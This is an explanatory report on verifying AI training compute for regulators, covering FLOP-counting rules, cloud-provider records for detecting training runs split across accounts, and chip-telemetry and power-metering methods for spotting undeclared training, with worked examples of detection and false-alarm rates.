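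AI chips run faster with less precise numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and the 989 trillion figure is for 16-bit. At the same utilisation, the example cluster would reach 10^25 FLOP in about nine days with 8-bit numbers. A developer that used the 16-bit peak for an 8-bit run would report about half the true total. When a run mixes number formats and the records don't show how much computation used each one, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the smallest format, which may overstate the compute.

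They apply the principle of equal counting less consistently to models with one-bit parameters. For these they suggest replacing the 6 in the design formula with as little as 0.16, a figure derived from energy savings. Energy per operation is a different quantity from the number of operations, so the Commission's rule does not obviously support that reduction.

### The dispute over exclusions

The Frontier Model Forum and its critics both want a common standard, but they disagree about what developers may leave out. The Forum would exclude discarded branches because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues agree, and compare the lessons from a failed branch to what any developer learns from earlier research. If failed experiments counted, two identical models could have very different compute totals only because one team made more mistakes.

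Critics, who believe the Forum represents industry interests, argue that its exclusions create loopholes. Their objection is strongest when the developer decides which label to use. A company might spend heavily on a large model, abandon it, and distil it into a smaller one. Because the large model's parameters do not appear in the product, the company could call that model a discarded branch under the Forum's rule. The Commission's research exemption is narrower, because it covers only work that helped through lessons people learnt. But the Commission's separate exemption for distillation still leaves out the compute that trained the large model.

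If several variants of one foundation model exceed a threshold, the Forum would also require a report only on the best of them in a fixed period, such as six months. The developer could use its own evaluation to determine which is best. This would save regulators from reading many nearly identical reports, but a variant with one dangerous skill could rank below a better all-round model and go unreported. The Forum would also count separately trained models separately, even if they work together in one product. This makes sense for a chatbot with a safety filter. It is more debatable for a product that combines several powerful models, although Erben and colleagues think such combinations rarely have abilities that no single part has.

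Recomputation is the easiest exclusion to accept, since it adds nothing to the model and anyone with the design can calculate its effect on the total. The Forum also accepts simplifications that change the total by less than 5%, much less than the Commission's 30%. A discarded branch should be excluded only if the developer can show that no parameters, data or outputs from it went into the final model.

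The European Commission does not count compute used for evaluations or red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Counting it would penalise developers for testing more. Erben and colleagues would still count training that a developer describes as safety work, because such training can also make a model more capable.

### Records that support an estimate

Providers must keep technical documentation on a model's design, training, computing resources and energy use, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request, according to the European Commission. The annex also expects them to record their assumptions and uncertainties. Based on the records that Erben and colleagues recommend, and on the exclusions above, an outsider would need:

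- the number and type of chips in each stage of training, with start and end dates
- measured utilisation and the number format for each stage
- the number of active parameters, the training tokens and the typical length of the texts
- the amount of synthetic data generated, including what the developer discarded, and the model that produced it
- a list of abandoned branches and of any parameters or data that the final model took from them

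Averages for each stage should usually be enough. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, some hardware fails about every 30 minutes, so complete logs for every chip would be very hard to use.

These records have to be consistent with one another. At 40% utilisation, the cluster of 16,000 H100s processes about 15 million tokens a second for the 70-billion-parameter model and finishes 15 trillion tokens in eleven and a half days. At 25% utilisation, the same work would take more than 18 days. If the developer claimed 25% to lower its chip-based estimate, it would also have to change the dates, the token count or the size of the model.

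Some false figures can't be detected from utilisation alone, because the normal range is wide. In the earlier example, 16,000 A100s could perform at most 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP in ten weeks. A reported total of 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP implies utilisation of about 31%, which is within the normal range. The missing 0.25 × 10^25 FLOP would be found only by comparing the report with the measured utilisation of 40%. The developer would then have to explain what the chips had been doing, and a dated job list made during the run would be better evidence than an explanation written after an inquiry began.

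Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than tenfold between the two methods as evidence of non-compliance, since honest estimates can differ by up to twofold. They also suggest a third estimate based on energy consumption. Comparing the estimates can expose mistakes and careless falsehoods, but a developer that invents a complete and consistent set of figures could pass every comparison. To catch this, an outsider would need a record from someone else, such as the cloud provider's bill.

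## Detecting split training runs from cloud providers' records

A developer that rents chips leaves records with the cloud providers that operate them. If it splits a training run across several accounts or providers, only someone who combines the records can see the total compute, and no current law on training compute requires cloud providers to combine them.

### What cloud providers record

Cloud providers keep records mainly to bill customers and keep machines working. The table is based on a comparison by Heim and colleagues of what each kind of record reveals and how easily a customer could disguise it.

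| Record | Why the cloud provider has it | What it shows about a job | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type and number of chips reserved, and how they are connected | To set up the machines | Whether the job could be large-scale training | Hardly |
| Hours in use | To send the bill | The most compute the job can have used | Hardly |
| Power draw and network traffic | To maintain the cluster | How hard the chips worked, and which machines worked together | Yes, probably at a cost in efficiency |
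| Activity of each chip's cores and memory | To improve the service; only some cloud providers collect it | The kind of job and, more precisely, its size | Yes, probably at a cost in efficiency |
| Code, training data and the model's parameters (its "weights") | Not normally collected | What the customer is building | Does not arise |

A cloud provider can use the chips and hours on a customer's bill to calculate the most compute the customer could have used. Counters inside the chips record how many instructions the chips have carried out, which allows a more accurate estimate. If the customer ran several jobs, even this estimate is only an upper limit on the compute used for any one model.

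Some customers rent "bare metal" machines and control all the software on them. The cloud provider may then have no access to the counters, but it still runs the network and power supply and bills the customer.

### Three kinds of compute structuring

Seferis and Fist divide compute structuring into three categories:

- **Sequential structuring:** the developer divides a run into stages, and each stage continues from the partly trained model that the previous one produced. Different accounts or cloud providers can host different stages. Seferis and Fist consider this the easiest and cheapest kind, because the training itself hardly changes.
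- **Parallel structuring:** several accounts or cloud providers train copies of the model at the same time on different data, and the copies exchange updates. Seferis and Fist call these "disaggregated" workloads.
- **Masking:** the developer makes training resemble another kind of work, such as inference or a scientific simulation.

To detect all three, they propose two algorithms. One labels individual jobs, and the other adds up a customer's jobs.

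### Labelling each job

If the customer declares that a job is training, the labelling algorithm accepts this. Otherwise it compares three quantities with set thresholds: the total number of operations, the number of operations per second, and the bandwidth between nodes, which is the rate at which the machines in the cluster can exchange data. The algorithm labels a job "training" if it reaches all three thresholds, "potentially training" if it reaches only one or two, and "non-training" if it reaches none.

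Large-scale training normally takes a great deal of computation, which the developer wants finished within months, and the chips have to exchange results constantly.

The limit for total operations has to be well below the legal threshold, or the algorithm would discard the pieces of a split run before anyone could add them up. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest screening at 10^24. They would base the bandwidth limit on the connections between the best current chips.

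They would set the limit on operations per second so low that a developer staying below it would need at least three or four years to train a frontier model. They assume that developers want a new model within about 18 months, and note that a typical run takes about 100 days. A model that took three years to train would be far behind its competitors, which Seferis and Fist regard as "effectively safe". They give no figure for this limit, but it is easy to calculate. Three years is about 9.5 × 10^7 seconds, so a run of 10^26 FLOP would have to stay below:

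10^26 ÷ (9.5 × 10^7) ≈ 1.06 × 10^18 FLOP/s

About 1,070 H100 chips reach that rate at peak speed.

This design also partly addresses masking. A customer can add activity to disguise a training job but cannot remove the computation that the training needs, so a large enough job will at least count as "potentially training". A real inference job of the same size gets the same label, so an inspector still has to find out which jobs are training.

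### Adding up a customer's jobs

The summing algorithm starts with one customer's identifier and a list of the customer's running and booked jobs. For each period the list covers, it takes the jobs that could be training and adds up those that follow one another. It also adds up jobs that run at the same time if they exchange more than a set amount of data, then combines the two groups. If the sum exceeds the legal threshold, or the combined rate exceeds the limit, the algorithm marks the customer for inspection.

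Suppose a customer runs four jobs of 3 × 10^25 FLOP one after another, each with a different cloud provider. Every job is below the 10^26 threshold of the American state laws, so no provider sees a run of reportable size. But each job is 30 times the screening level of 10^24, so the labelling algorithm keeps all four. The summing algorithm's total is 0.9 × 10^26 after three jobs and 1.2 × 10^26 after four, so the customer crosses the threshold a third of the way through the last job.

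The rate gives a much earlier warning. On the cluster of 16,000 H100s in the earlier example, each job takes about 55 days at 40% utilisation. The cluster's peak speed is about 15 times the limit, so the algorithm would flag the customer as soon as it booked the first job. Heim and colleagues also advise cloud providers to estimate the rate as well as the total, because a customer that moves between providers can keep its total at each one low while its rate stays high.

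If the four jobs ran at the same time instead, the algorithm would add them up only if they exchanged enough data. To set the threshold, Seferis and Fist would multiply the size of a frontier model by the expected number of updates, then lower the result by a few orders of magnitude to be safe. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, is 140 gigabytes. A cluster that sent that much after each of 100,000 training steps would send 14 million gigabytes in total.

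Being marked for inspection does not mean that the customer has broken the law. The four jobs might have trained four separate models of 3 × 10^25 FLOP each, none of which is a frontier model under the state laws. The cloud providers' records could look exactly the same in both cases. To tell them apart, an inspector would need to know whether each job started from the parameters that the previous one produced, which the cloud providers do not normally record. (In the EU the question would matter less, since each job exceeds the 10^25 threshold by itself.)

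### How far the argument holds

Seferis and Fist reason through possible cases and conclude that detection is "likely feasible", but they have not run the algorithms on a cloud provider's records. Some cloud providers have published data on the jobs they host, but Seferis and Fist acknowledge that these jobs are unlike frontier training. So nobody knows how often the method would miss a split run or raise a false alarm.

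The false-alarm rate could be high, because the summing algorithm as written flags any customer with a high rate of computation, even if the total is small. Anyone who rented more than about 1,070 H100s would face inspection, including a company that used them for a day or only to answer users' requests. With the EU threshold of 10^25, the limit would be about 107 H100s.

Seferis and Fist accept unnecessary inspections in order to miss fewer runs, and expect the burden to be modest because few companies can afford to train a frontier model. But many more companies can afford a thousand chips than can afford a frontier run. A regulator could reduce alarms by requiring both a high rate and a substantial total, although the warning would then come later. Heim and colleagues are more cautious about false alarms. They think even a 5% error rate may be too high if an error means reporting an innocent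 customer to a regulator.

The argument also assumes that fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier training run. This may be true of a complete run, but a company that hosts one piece of a split run needs far less hardware. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s perform 10^24 FLOP in about a month. An arrangement limited to the largest cloud providers could miss pieces hosted by smaller ones.

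Heim and colleagues also argue that the small number of cloud providers makes it hard to evade a threshold by splitting a training run. A new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much training compute as the last. If the threshold is just above the compute of current models, a developer would have to divide its next model among more than ten providers to keep every share below it, and would struggle to find that many. This argument works for a model far above the threshold, but a run only slightly above it, such as one of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, needs only two providers, or a single one that does not realise that two of its customers are the same company.

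That last possibility is the most serious weakness of the summing algorithm, which looks at one customer identifier at a time. Suppose the developer, its affiliate and two resellers each sign for one of the four jobs. The algorithm then finds four customers with 3 × 10^25 FLOP each, all well below 10^26. The rate limit would still flag all four jobs, but four inspectors might each find one job of a lawful size. Someone first has to establish that the accounts belong together, which depends on identity checks. Seferis and Fist assume that cloud providers can do these checks, but Heim and colleagues list reliably linking accounts to real companies as a problem that still needs work.

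None of this helps much when the developer runs its own data centres, or when the cloud provider is a close business partner. A developer and its partner both gain from fast progress, which gives them a reason to agree on false records. For these cases, Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections by the regulator.

### Sharing records among cloud providers

A cloud provider can combine the records of its own data centres fairly easily. To detect a run that a developer has split between providers, the providers have to share information with one another or send it to a central body. Seferis and Fist expect this to be technically simple, since the records already exist and identifiers could replace customers' names. They think the main obstacle is political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to cooperate.

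Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the US Commerce Department, proposed that cloud providers share information about customers approaching the compute threshold. They suggested using private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the others. A provider would learn that a customer near the threshold was also using a lot of compute elsewhere, but nothing about its competitor's other customers. The technique matches only identical entries, so it would not connect a developer with an affiliate that had signed up under another name.

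Competition law is a further difficulty. Cloud providers compete for the same customers, and some also train models, so a list of who is renting large clusters would be commercially valuable. Heim and Egan therefore discuss one-way reporting, in which companies send information to the government and receive none in return. They recommend it for another proposal, under which cloud providers would report every six months how much compute they supply to each region. A sudden rise in a region's use below the threshold might suggest that developers there had started splitting their runs, but regional totals would not identify them.

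Privacy law should be less of an obstacle, because it mainly protects individuals, and customers on this scale are companies. Heim and colleagues still want to limit what reaches the government. They suggest, among other things, that a cloud provider should report a customer only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would protect confidential information well but would work badly against split runs, because a run is split so that each provider has no grounds for suspicion.

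### Training across distant clusters

The method for detecting parallel structuring relies on the copies of a model exchanging large amounts of data. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes newer training algorithms that reduce this exchange, often by as much as 500 times. A 500-fold reduction would cut the 14 million gigabytes in the earlier example to 28,000, and ordinary internet connections might then be fast enough for training.

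These algorithms can be used for distributed training, where one organisation coordinates work at several distant sites, or for decentralised training, where many people contribute chips and no central organisation is in charge. Decentralised training is a particular problem for the summing algorithm, because there may be no single customer whose jobs it could add up.

Seferis and Fist considered such methods and thought their approach would still work. They argue that even with a thousandfold reduction in the data exchanged, a frontier run would exchange a noticeable amount at regular intervals, whereas a normal training run exchanges nothing with the outside world. The claim about normal runs is now weaker. According to Kryś and colleagues, developers have already trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 across several data centres, and the difficulty of getting enough electricity at one site will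 make the practice more common. Traffic between clusters is therefore a poor sign of evasion unless the developer has failed to declare it.

Regular intervals between updates may not be a dependable sign of a split run either. The participants in INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and Kryś and colleagues think a developer could probably disguise such a pattern. They consider parallel structuring much more feasible than before, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to attempt it. They also say work on identity checks and job monitoring is progressing too slowly to keep up.

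It is less certain that these methods work for frontier models. The experiments that Seferis and Fist cite trained models of at most 1 billion parameters on four servers with eight chips each. Kryś and colleagues report that start-ups have since trained models of about 10 billion parameters using chips on different continents. Those models performed worse than others of similar size, although their developers were mainly trying to show that such training was possible. The simulation in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* suggests that developers could exceed current thresholds with dispersed hardware, at a higher cost than in one data centre. The paper recommends chip registries and whistleblower programmes in response.

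Seferis and Fist concede that their method would fail if the copies needed to exchange almost no data. This could happen if a developer trained the parts of a mixture-of-experts model separately and combined them at the end. The records would then show several jobs with no visible connection. A regulator could add up all of a customer's parallel jobs, whether or not they exchange data, but many more innocent customers would then exceed the limit.

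Low-communication training changes where computation takes place, but Kryś and colleagues stress that it does not reduce the amount a model needs. As long as the developer rents its chips, cloud providers still bill someone for the hours. Small clusters that no cloud provider operates and no regulator monitors are a greater danger. *The Closing Window* (2026) discusses several responses, including limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and lowering their maximum size, but warns that tracking smaller clusters would be harder and more intrusive. Internet companies could also look for suspicious data transfers, although a competent developer might be able to hide them.

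*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites Mueller, who argues that AI compute is "just distributed computing" and that governing it would require total control of the world's distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best. This is a strong objection to any scheme that claims to find every large run, but a weaker one to using cloud providers' records, which requires information only about customers who rent a great deal of compute. Those records would still miss developers who don't rent.

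### Compute provisioning audits

A regulator could also start with a simpler method than the two algorithms. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) propose "compute provisioning audits" to establish how much compute a cloud provider supplies to each customer. They think the United States could introduce these audits within about a year.

The proposal concerns export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces. BIS might, for example, let a foreign cloud provider buy American chips on condition that it supplies no more than a set amount of compute to customers outside the United States, and the audits would check whether it kept to the limit. This use is still hypothetical because, as of July 2026, the export regulations did not directly cover access to chips through the cloud. The same totals would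 help a regulator look for unreported training runs.

An audit would have four steps, all of which the cloud provider performs:

1. It collects its records of allocated hardware and billed use, links them to each customer's identifier, and adds telemetry such as power draw where it has any.
2. It calculates each customer's compute with the chip-based formula given earlier. If it cannot measure utilisation, it assumes a standard figure or makes an estimate from power use.
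3. It adds up all of the customer's jobs in the period and compares the result with the chip-hours on the bill.
4. Twice a year, it sends the totals and the supporting records to BIS or an accredited auditor.

The assumed utilisation could affect whether a customer appears to cross a threshold. If the four jobs in the earlier example ran at 40% utilisation and the cloud providers assumed 30%, their combined total would be estimated at 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10^26. A regulator could avoid such underestimates by setting a high standard figure and letting customers show that their real utilisation was lower.

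What the proposal calls an audit is mostly an outside party's review of documents the cloud provider has prepared. A cloud provider that falsified both the calculation and the bill could pass. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their proposals depend to some degree on trusting the companies that supply the documents. The United States has no system yet for accrediting such auditors.

Twice-yearly reports would often come too late to stop a training run. If a typical run takes about 100 days, a developer could start and finish one between two reports. The audits would be more useful to an investigator who already suspected a developer and wanted to know how much compute it had rented and from whom.

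Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits' effectiveness as "medium", meaning that they provide meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could find a way around them. The rating is based on judgement rather than a test. They acknowledge that a customer could spread its work over several cloud providers, and say that the audits would probably need a platform for sharing information, similar to the arrangements banks use to detect fraud. This would again require a way to identify the same customer under different names.

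Because the audits are fairly intrusive, Avellar and Grunewald suggest limiting them to customers that use more than a set number of chip-hours in a quarter and are in countries where the risk of prohibited use is high. Those limits make sense for export controls. To enforce the American state laws, a regulator would also need totals for customers in the United States, where many of the developers subject to those laws are based.

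## Detecting undeclared training from chip telemetry and power use

A cloud provider's bill does not show whether chips were used for training or inference. Hardware measurements can help, because training uses power and memory in a distinctive way. An inspector can also take these measurements in a data centre where the developer owns the chips and there is no bill.

### Why training leaves a physical trace

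Training takes about three times as much computation per token as inference, and roughly three times the energy, because the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that a developer can spread this energy use over a longer period or train on fewer tokens, but cannot avoid it.

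After the backward pass, the chip updates the model's parameters in a short stage that produces a distinct signal. This stage probably depends more on the speed of the chip's memory than on arithmetic, so the chip briefly draws less current. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) found that this stage was the most helpful for recognising training.

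In a large run, thousands of chips also compute at the same time, then exchange results before any of them starts the next step. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that the chips' power use falls by about 30% while they communicate, and that the whole cycle takes about a second. Inference usually has no such rhythm, because requests arrive at different times and the mix each chip handles constantly changes.

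A single reading is rarely enough to tell training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of non-training work on one type of chip. In about 35% of them, the balance between arithmetic and memory traffic was within the range typical of training. Detectors therefore track how the readings change over time.

### Monitoring a tenant and monitoring an operator

How trustworthy the readings are depends on who controls the machine. When a tenant rents the chips, the cloud provider can normally read the chips' counters directly, so the readings are genuine even if the tenant disguises its work.

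An operator, which may also be the developer, controls the software that reads the counters, so it could switch the readings off, invent them or replay a recording of permitted work. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues warn in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) that whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current chips. A better detector does not solve this, because it can only analyse the figures it receives.

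The counters on a bare-metal machine are no more trustworthy than an operator's, but the cloud provider can still measure the machine's electricity use.

Built-in counters are therefore most useful to a cloud provider monitoring its tenants. A regulator monitoring an operator needs either counters that the operator cannot forge or its own instrument outside the machine.

### Built-in counters

Nvidia's chips come with counters that any monitoring program can read without noticeably slowing the chip's work. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of them once a second. These show how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, the power draw, the temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing in and out. None reveals the model's parameters or its training data.

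They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, about 117 chip-hours in total. There were 867 training runs, 352 inference runs and 185 runs of other work, such as scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. They disguised 421 of the training runs. They used the recordings to build a classifier, a program that sorts new recordings into training and everything else. Given 30 seconds of readings, it was right 98.2% of the time. It recognised 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of everything else as training.

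If a 3% false-alarm rate applied separately to each of the 2,880 half-minute periods in a day, a chip that did only inference would raise about 86 false alarms a day. In practice the errors would probably cluster, so that some non-training jobs triggered the classifier repeatedly and others never did. A cloud provider would have to combine many readings before it acted. It could also require a higher score before flagging a job, but it would then miss more training.

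Rahman and Tajdari tested the classifier against evasion over five rounds. In each round, they devised new ways to disguise training, then retrained the classifier on them. The 20 families of disguise changed the timing or intensity of training, reduced its memory use, imitated other programs or mixed training with permitted work. Once the classifier had examples of a disguise, it recognised it every time.

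A developer might use a disguise that the regulator had never seen. Rahman and Tajdari therefore left each family of disguises out of the examples in turn and checked whether the classifier still recognised it. Accuracy averaged 92.2%, but it ranged from 43% to 87% on unseen versions of the hardest disguises, which they had designed with full knowledge of how the classifier worked.

Rahman and Tajdari describe this last case as a disaster for the regulator, equivalent to a developer stealing the detector. It may be more likely than this description suggests, because many people would have access to the detector if many cloud providers used the same one. Rahman and Tajdari have also published theirs so that other researchers can attack it. A regulator would have to keep updating its detector, as companies do with antivirus software.

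Training on several chips at once was easier to recognise. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of it, even when the disguise was unfamiliar. The chips have to exchange data throughout the run, so a developer has more signals to hide.

These results come from single machines with up to eight chips and models of up to 70 billion parameters, while a frontier run uses thousands of such machines. Rahman and Tajdari expect a run of that size to remain recognisable because it needs so much communication, but they have not tested this. Their recordings also lacked some common workloads, including inference services with many simultaneous users. A cloud provider would want to know the classifier's false-alarm rate for those services before using it. For an operator's own chips, the results hold only if the counters are protected from forgery.

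If the results hold at scale, the classifier could help determine whether the large jobs that Seferis and Fist's algorithm labels only "potentially training" are in fact training runs.

### Measurements that do not rely on the counters

Measuring a computer's electricity supply can reveal some of the activity that the chip's counters miss. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a cheap smart plug and compared its readings with the chip's own. In ordinary AI and scientific work, the rest of the computer used 68–80 watts. Under several of the disguises, it used 180–230 watts because its main processor was working hard to manage the concealment.

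Monfared and colleagues consider the case in which an inspector can trust neither the chip nor the computer that contains it. The inspector sends the chip a calculation whose answer is easy to check and times the response. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer should arrive late. Another test measures how quickly the chip can read data that should be in its own memory. If other work has filled that memory, the data have to come from elsewhere, which takes longer.

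A delay can show that a chip is busy, but not that it is training a model. Monfared and colleagues call their measurements indicators of use and do not claim they are proof. Some of the calculations also use a lot of power, so an inspector who ran them constantly would add to the data centre's costs.

The inspector could instead measure the current flowing into a chip. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models missing from its training data.

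The researchers then tested four kinds of disguise, leaving each one in turn out of the classifier's training examples. The classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule based on the dip in current during the update stage raised the fourth's detection rate to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28–69%.

The operator cannot forge readings from a probe it does not control. But someone has to install and protect the probe, and Gargiulo and Kulp think the regulator would probably need to monitor the site continuously. Fully covering a cluster of 16,000 chips would take one probe per chip, although an inspector might be able to monitor a random sample.

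Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, uses a similar probe to answer the simpler question of whether a chip is running the work its operator declared. The detector compares the chip's current with recordings of the declared work and raises an alarm if the two differ. Because it does not try to recognise training, it needs no examples of training or of disguises.

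In tests on one H200, this detector flagged at least 99.9% of the periods that contained hidden training, including training disguised in five ways. It caught all 188 hidden episodes in one day's recordings, typically within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time, so the test provides little evidence of how many false alarms a busy inference service would cause.

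The method depends on good reference recordings. If the operator trains a model while the inspector is recording the declared work, the detector can end up classifying training as normal, with no sign that it has failed. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and later run known training jobs to check that the detector still flags them. The tests used one model of 168 million parameters and three declared activities. A company that serves many models would have much more to declare and record, and nobody has measured how the workload would grow.

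### Metering a whole facility

One power meter can also cover an entire data centre. Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power use of a facility whose main job was either training or declared inference, with several small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background. They assumed the inspector owned the meter and the operator could not tamper with it.

The detector looks for the cycle of computing and communicating, which is not perfectly regular. Every step has to wait for the slowest chip, so an overheated chip or a congested network can slow the whole run for anything from seconds to hours. A test for a single fixed frequency soon loses the signal. In the simulations, one such test detected 98% of runs with a steady cycle but only 23% when the cycle drifted by about 0.4 cycles a second. Kimpson and colleagues therefore adapted a method from sonar that can follow a changing tone:

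1. Cut a five-minute recording into overlapping pieces of 16 seconds.
2. In each piece, measure how strongly the power fluctuates at each frequency from 0.3 to 1.7 cycles a second, compared with the median for that piece.
3. Find the path from piece to piece that follows the strongest fluctuations without changing frequency too much.
4. Raise an alarm if the path's score exceeds a set limit.

The score is:

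V = (total strength along the path − total change in frequency) ÷ number of pieces

Strength is the natural logarithm of the comparison in step 2, and one unit of change in frequency is 1/16 Hz. A path can follow a drifting cycle if the signal is strong enough to outweigh the penalty for changing frequency. Random fluctuations rarely produce a high score, because their strongest frequency usually shifts a lot from one piece to the next.

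Kimpson and colleagues set the alarm threshold so that 1% of recordings without a large training run would trigger it. At that threshold, the detector recognised at least 96% of the recordings with undisguised training. To achieve this, it needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32%, because averaging over a whole cycle removes most of the signal. An ordinary electricity meter that records consumption every few minutes would be too slow.

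An operator can try to hide training by breaking up its rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways to do this at various strengths, making 46 combinations. In 43 of them, the detector still recognised at least 95% of recordings. The strongest concealment they found hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings.

A large training run lasts much longer than five minutes, so the inspector can combine the evidence from many recordings. Waiting for a single alarm would not work, because a day contains 288 five-minute recordings and an innocent facility would raise about three alarms at a 1% rate. The detector instead compares each recording with 5,000 simulated ones that contain no large training run. If a fraction p of these have a score at least as high, the new recording receives a weight of:

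e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

The detector multiplies the weights together and flags the facility if the product exceeds 1,000. In theory this keeps the false-alarm rate below 0.1% per run, however long the inspector watches. A recording at the edge of the top 1% has a weight of 5, so five of these in a row would give 3,125 and flag the facility. A recording in the bottom three-quarters has a weight below 1, so it lowers the product and makes a flag less likely.

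With this test, the detector caught 44% of the most strongly concealed runs within an hour and 87% within a day. Nearly all of the remaining 13% would have gone undetected however long the inspector watched, because too few of their recordings stood out from those of a compliant facility.

Concealment also makes training less efficient. In an experiment with a model of 30 million parameters, the strongest concealment method needed 93% more compute to reach the same loss, or 81% more after Kimpson and colleagues had tuned the training to suit it. If the 93% applied to a run that would otherwise take 10^26 FLOP, the extra compute would cost about $65 million at the rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed. The extra operations would also count towards a compute threshold, because they would be part of the training.

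The method's detection and false-alarm rates could both be different in a real data centre, because all the power readings are simulated. The training part of the simulation is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues devised the inference part themselves and have not compared it with real readings.

Other machines and programs can have a rhythm similar to that of training. Kimpson and colleagues simulated five such loads, including a repetitive non-AI program, inference requests that arrived at regular intervals and a fluctuating power controller. Three more-elaborate versions of the detector mistook each of the five for training at least 97% of the time. An inspector could keep a list of the known sources of such rhythms at each facility, but an operator that knew the list might be able to exploit it.

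A battery or similar equipment between the chips and the meter could also smooth out the cycle, in which case the inspector would need a meter between that equipment and the chips. An operator might install such equipment for an innocent reason, since large training runs cause power swings that can strain the electricity grid. The detector is also not designed for training without a regular, synchronised cycle.

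The results are harder to apply under current reporting laws, which allow developers to train models below the threshold without reporting them. A facility that did this openly could set off the detector every day. The method is most useful where an operator has declared that it runs only inference. At other facilities, the inspector also needs to know how large the training run was.

### Estimating the amount of computation from power

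Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show that a facility's total energy use gives only a weak limit on how many operations its chips performed. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's settings. In tests on an A100, it ranged from about 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule).

An inspector has to accept any energy total that the declared work could explain. If that work used less energy than the inspector has to allow for, the difference could have powered hidden work:

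hidden operations ≤ (declared operations × range of energy per declared operation + uncertainty about idle energy) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

The hidden work must also fit into the time the declared work leaves free. In the worst case, these two limits allow hidden work equal to 1.16 times the chip's capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because capacity is measured in the declared number format, and the hidden work might use a faster one. This upper limit is cautious, but Kimpson and colleagues also constructed a schedule that could hide 0.41 times the capacity. If the inspector can re-run the declared work and observe the chip's settings, among other checks, the upper limit falls to 0.059.

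The 16,000 A100s in the earlier example could perform 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP in ten weeks. If the fractions above applied to them, total energy alone could not rule out 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP of hidden computation, well above the EU threshold. The strongest checks would reduce the amount that could go undetected to about 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Power readings are therefore better evidence that a facility trained a model than of how much compute it used. To determine the amount, an investigator would still need records of how many chips ran and for how long.

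### How often an alarm is right

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* noted that no published study gave false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. Researchers have since published several such rates, but only from single chips and simulations. The chance that a flagged facility is hiding training depends on how common hidden training is (the base rate) as well as on the false-alarm rate.

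Suppose that one facility-day in 1,000 hides training. The detector catches 87% of those days and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In a million facility-days:

- 1,000 hide training, and the detector flags 870 of them
- 999,000 do not, and the detector flags 999 of them

The proportion of alarms that are right is:

870 ÷ (870 + 999) ≈ 47%

More than half of the alarms would therefore concern innocent facilities, even though the detector wrongly flags only one innocent day in 1,000.

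The result is sensitive to both assumptions. Kimpson and colleagues' simulations produced three false alarms in 2,000 days without hidden training, a rate of 0.15%. With so few alarms, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 0.44%. The table gives the proportion of alarms that would be correct at different rates, if the detector still caught 87% of hidden training.

| Facility-days that hide training | 0.1% false alarms | 0.15% false alarms | 0.44% false alarms |
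|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 85% | 67% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 47% | 37% | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8% | 5% | 2% |

A regulator would not know which row applied to it, but it could raise the base rate by monitoring only facilities it already had some reason to suspect. The same alarm would then be more likely to be correct.

In the original example, a day without an alarm reduces the probability of hidden training from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 7,700. But this is an average, and an operator that has found an effective disguise might avoid an alarm every day.

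Repeated alarms at one facility add less evidence than they seem to, because they may share a cause unrelated to training. If a machine with a regular cycle set off Monday's alarm, it will probably set off another on Tuesday. A different kind of evidence is more useful. Suppose an inspector finds a record that is ten times as likely to exist at a facility that hides training as at one that does not. If the record is independent of the power readings, it raises the probability of hidden training from 47% to about 90%.

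An alarm therefore justifies an inquiry but not a finding of fault. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors investigate because it may have an innocent cause, such as an accidental error or a necessary change to the declared work. An inspector could first ask the operator what was running at the time and check whether the declared jobs account for the readings. Even if the work was training, the readings do not show who directed it or whether anyone had a duty to report it.

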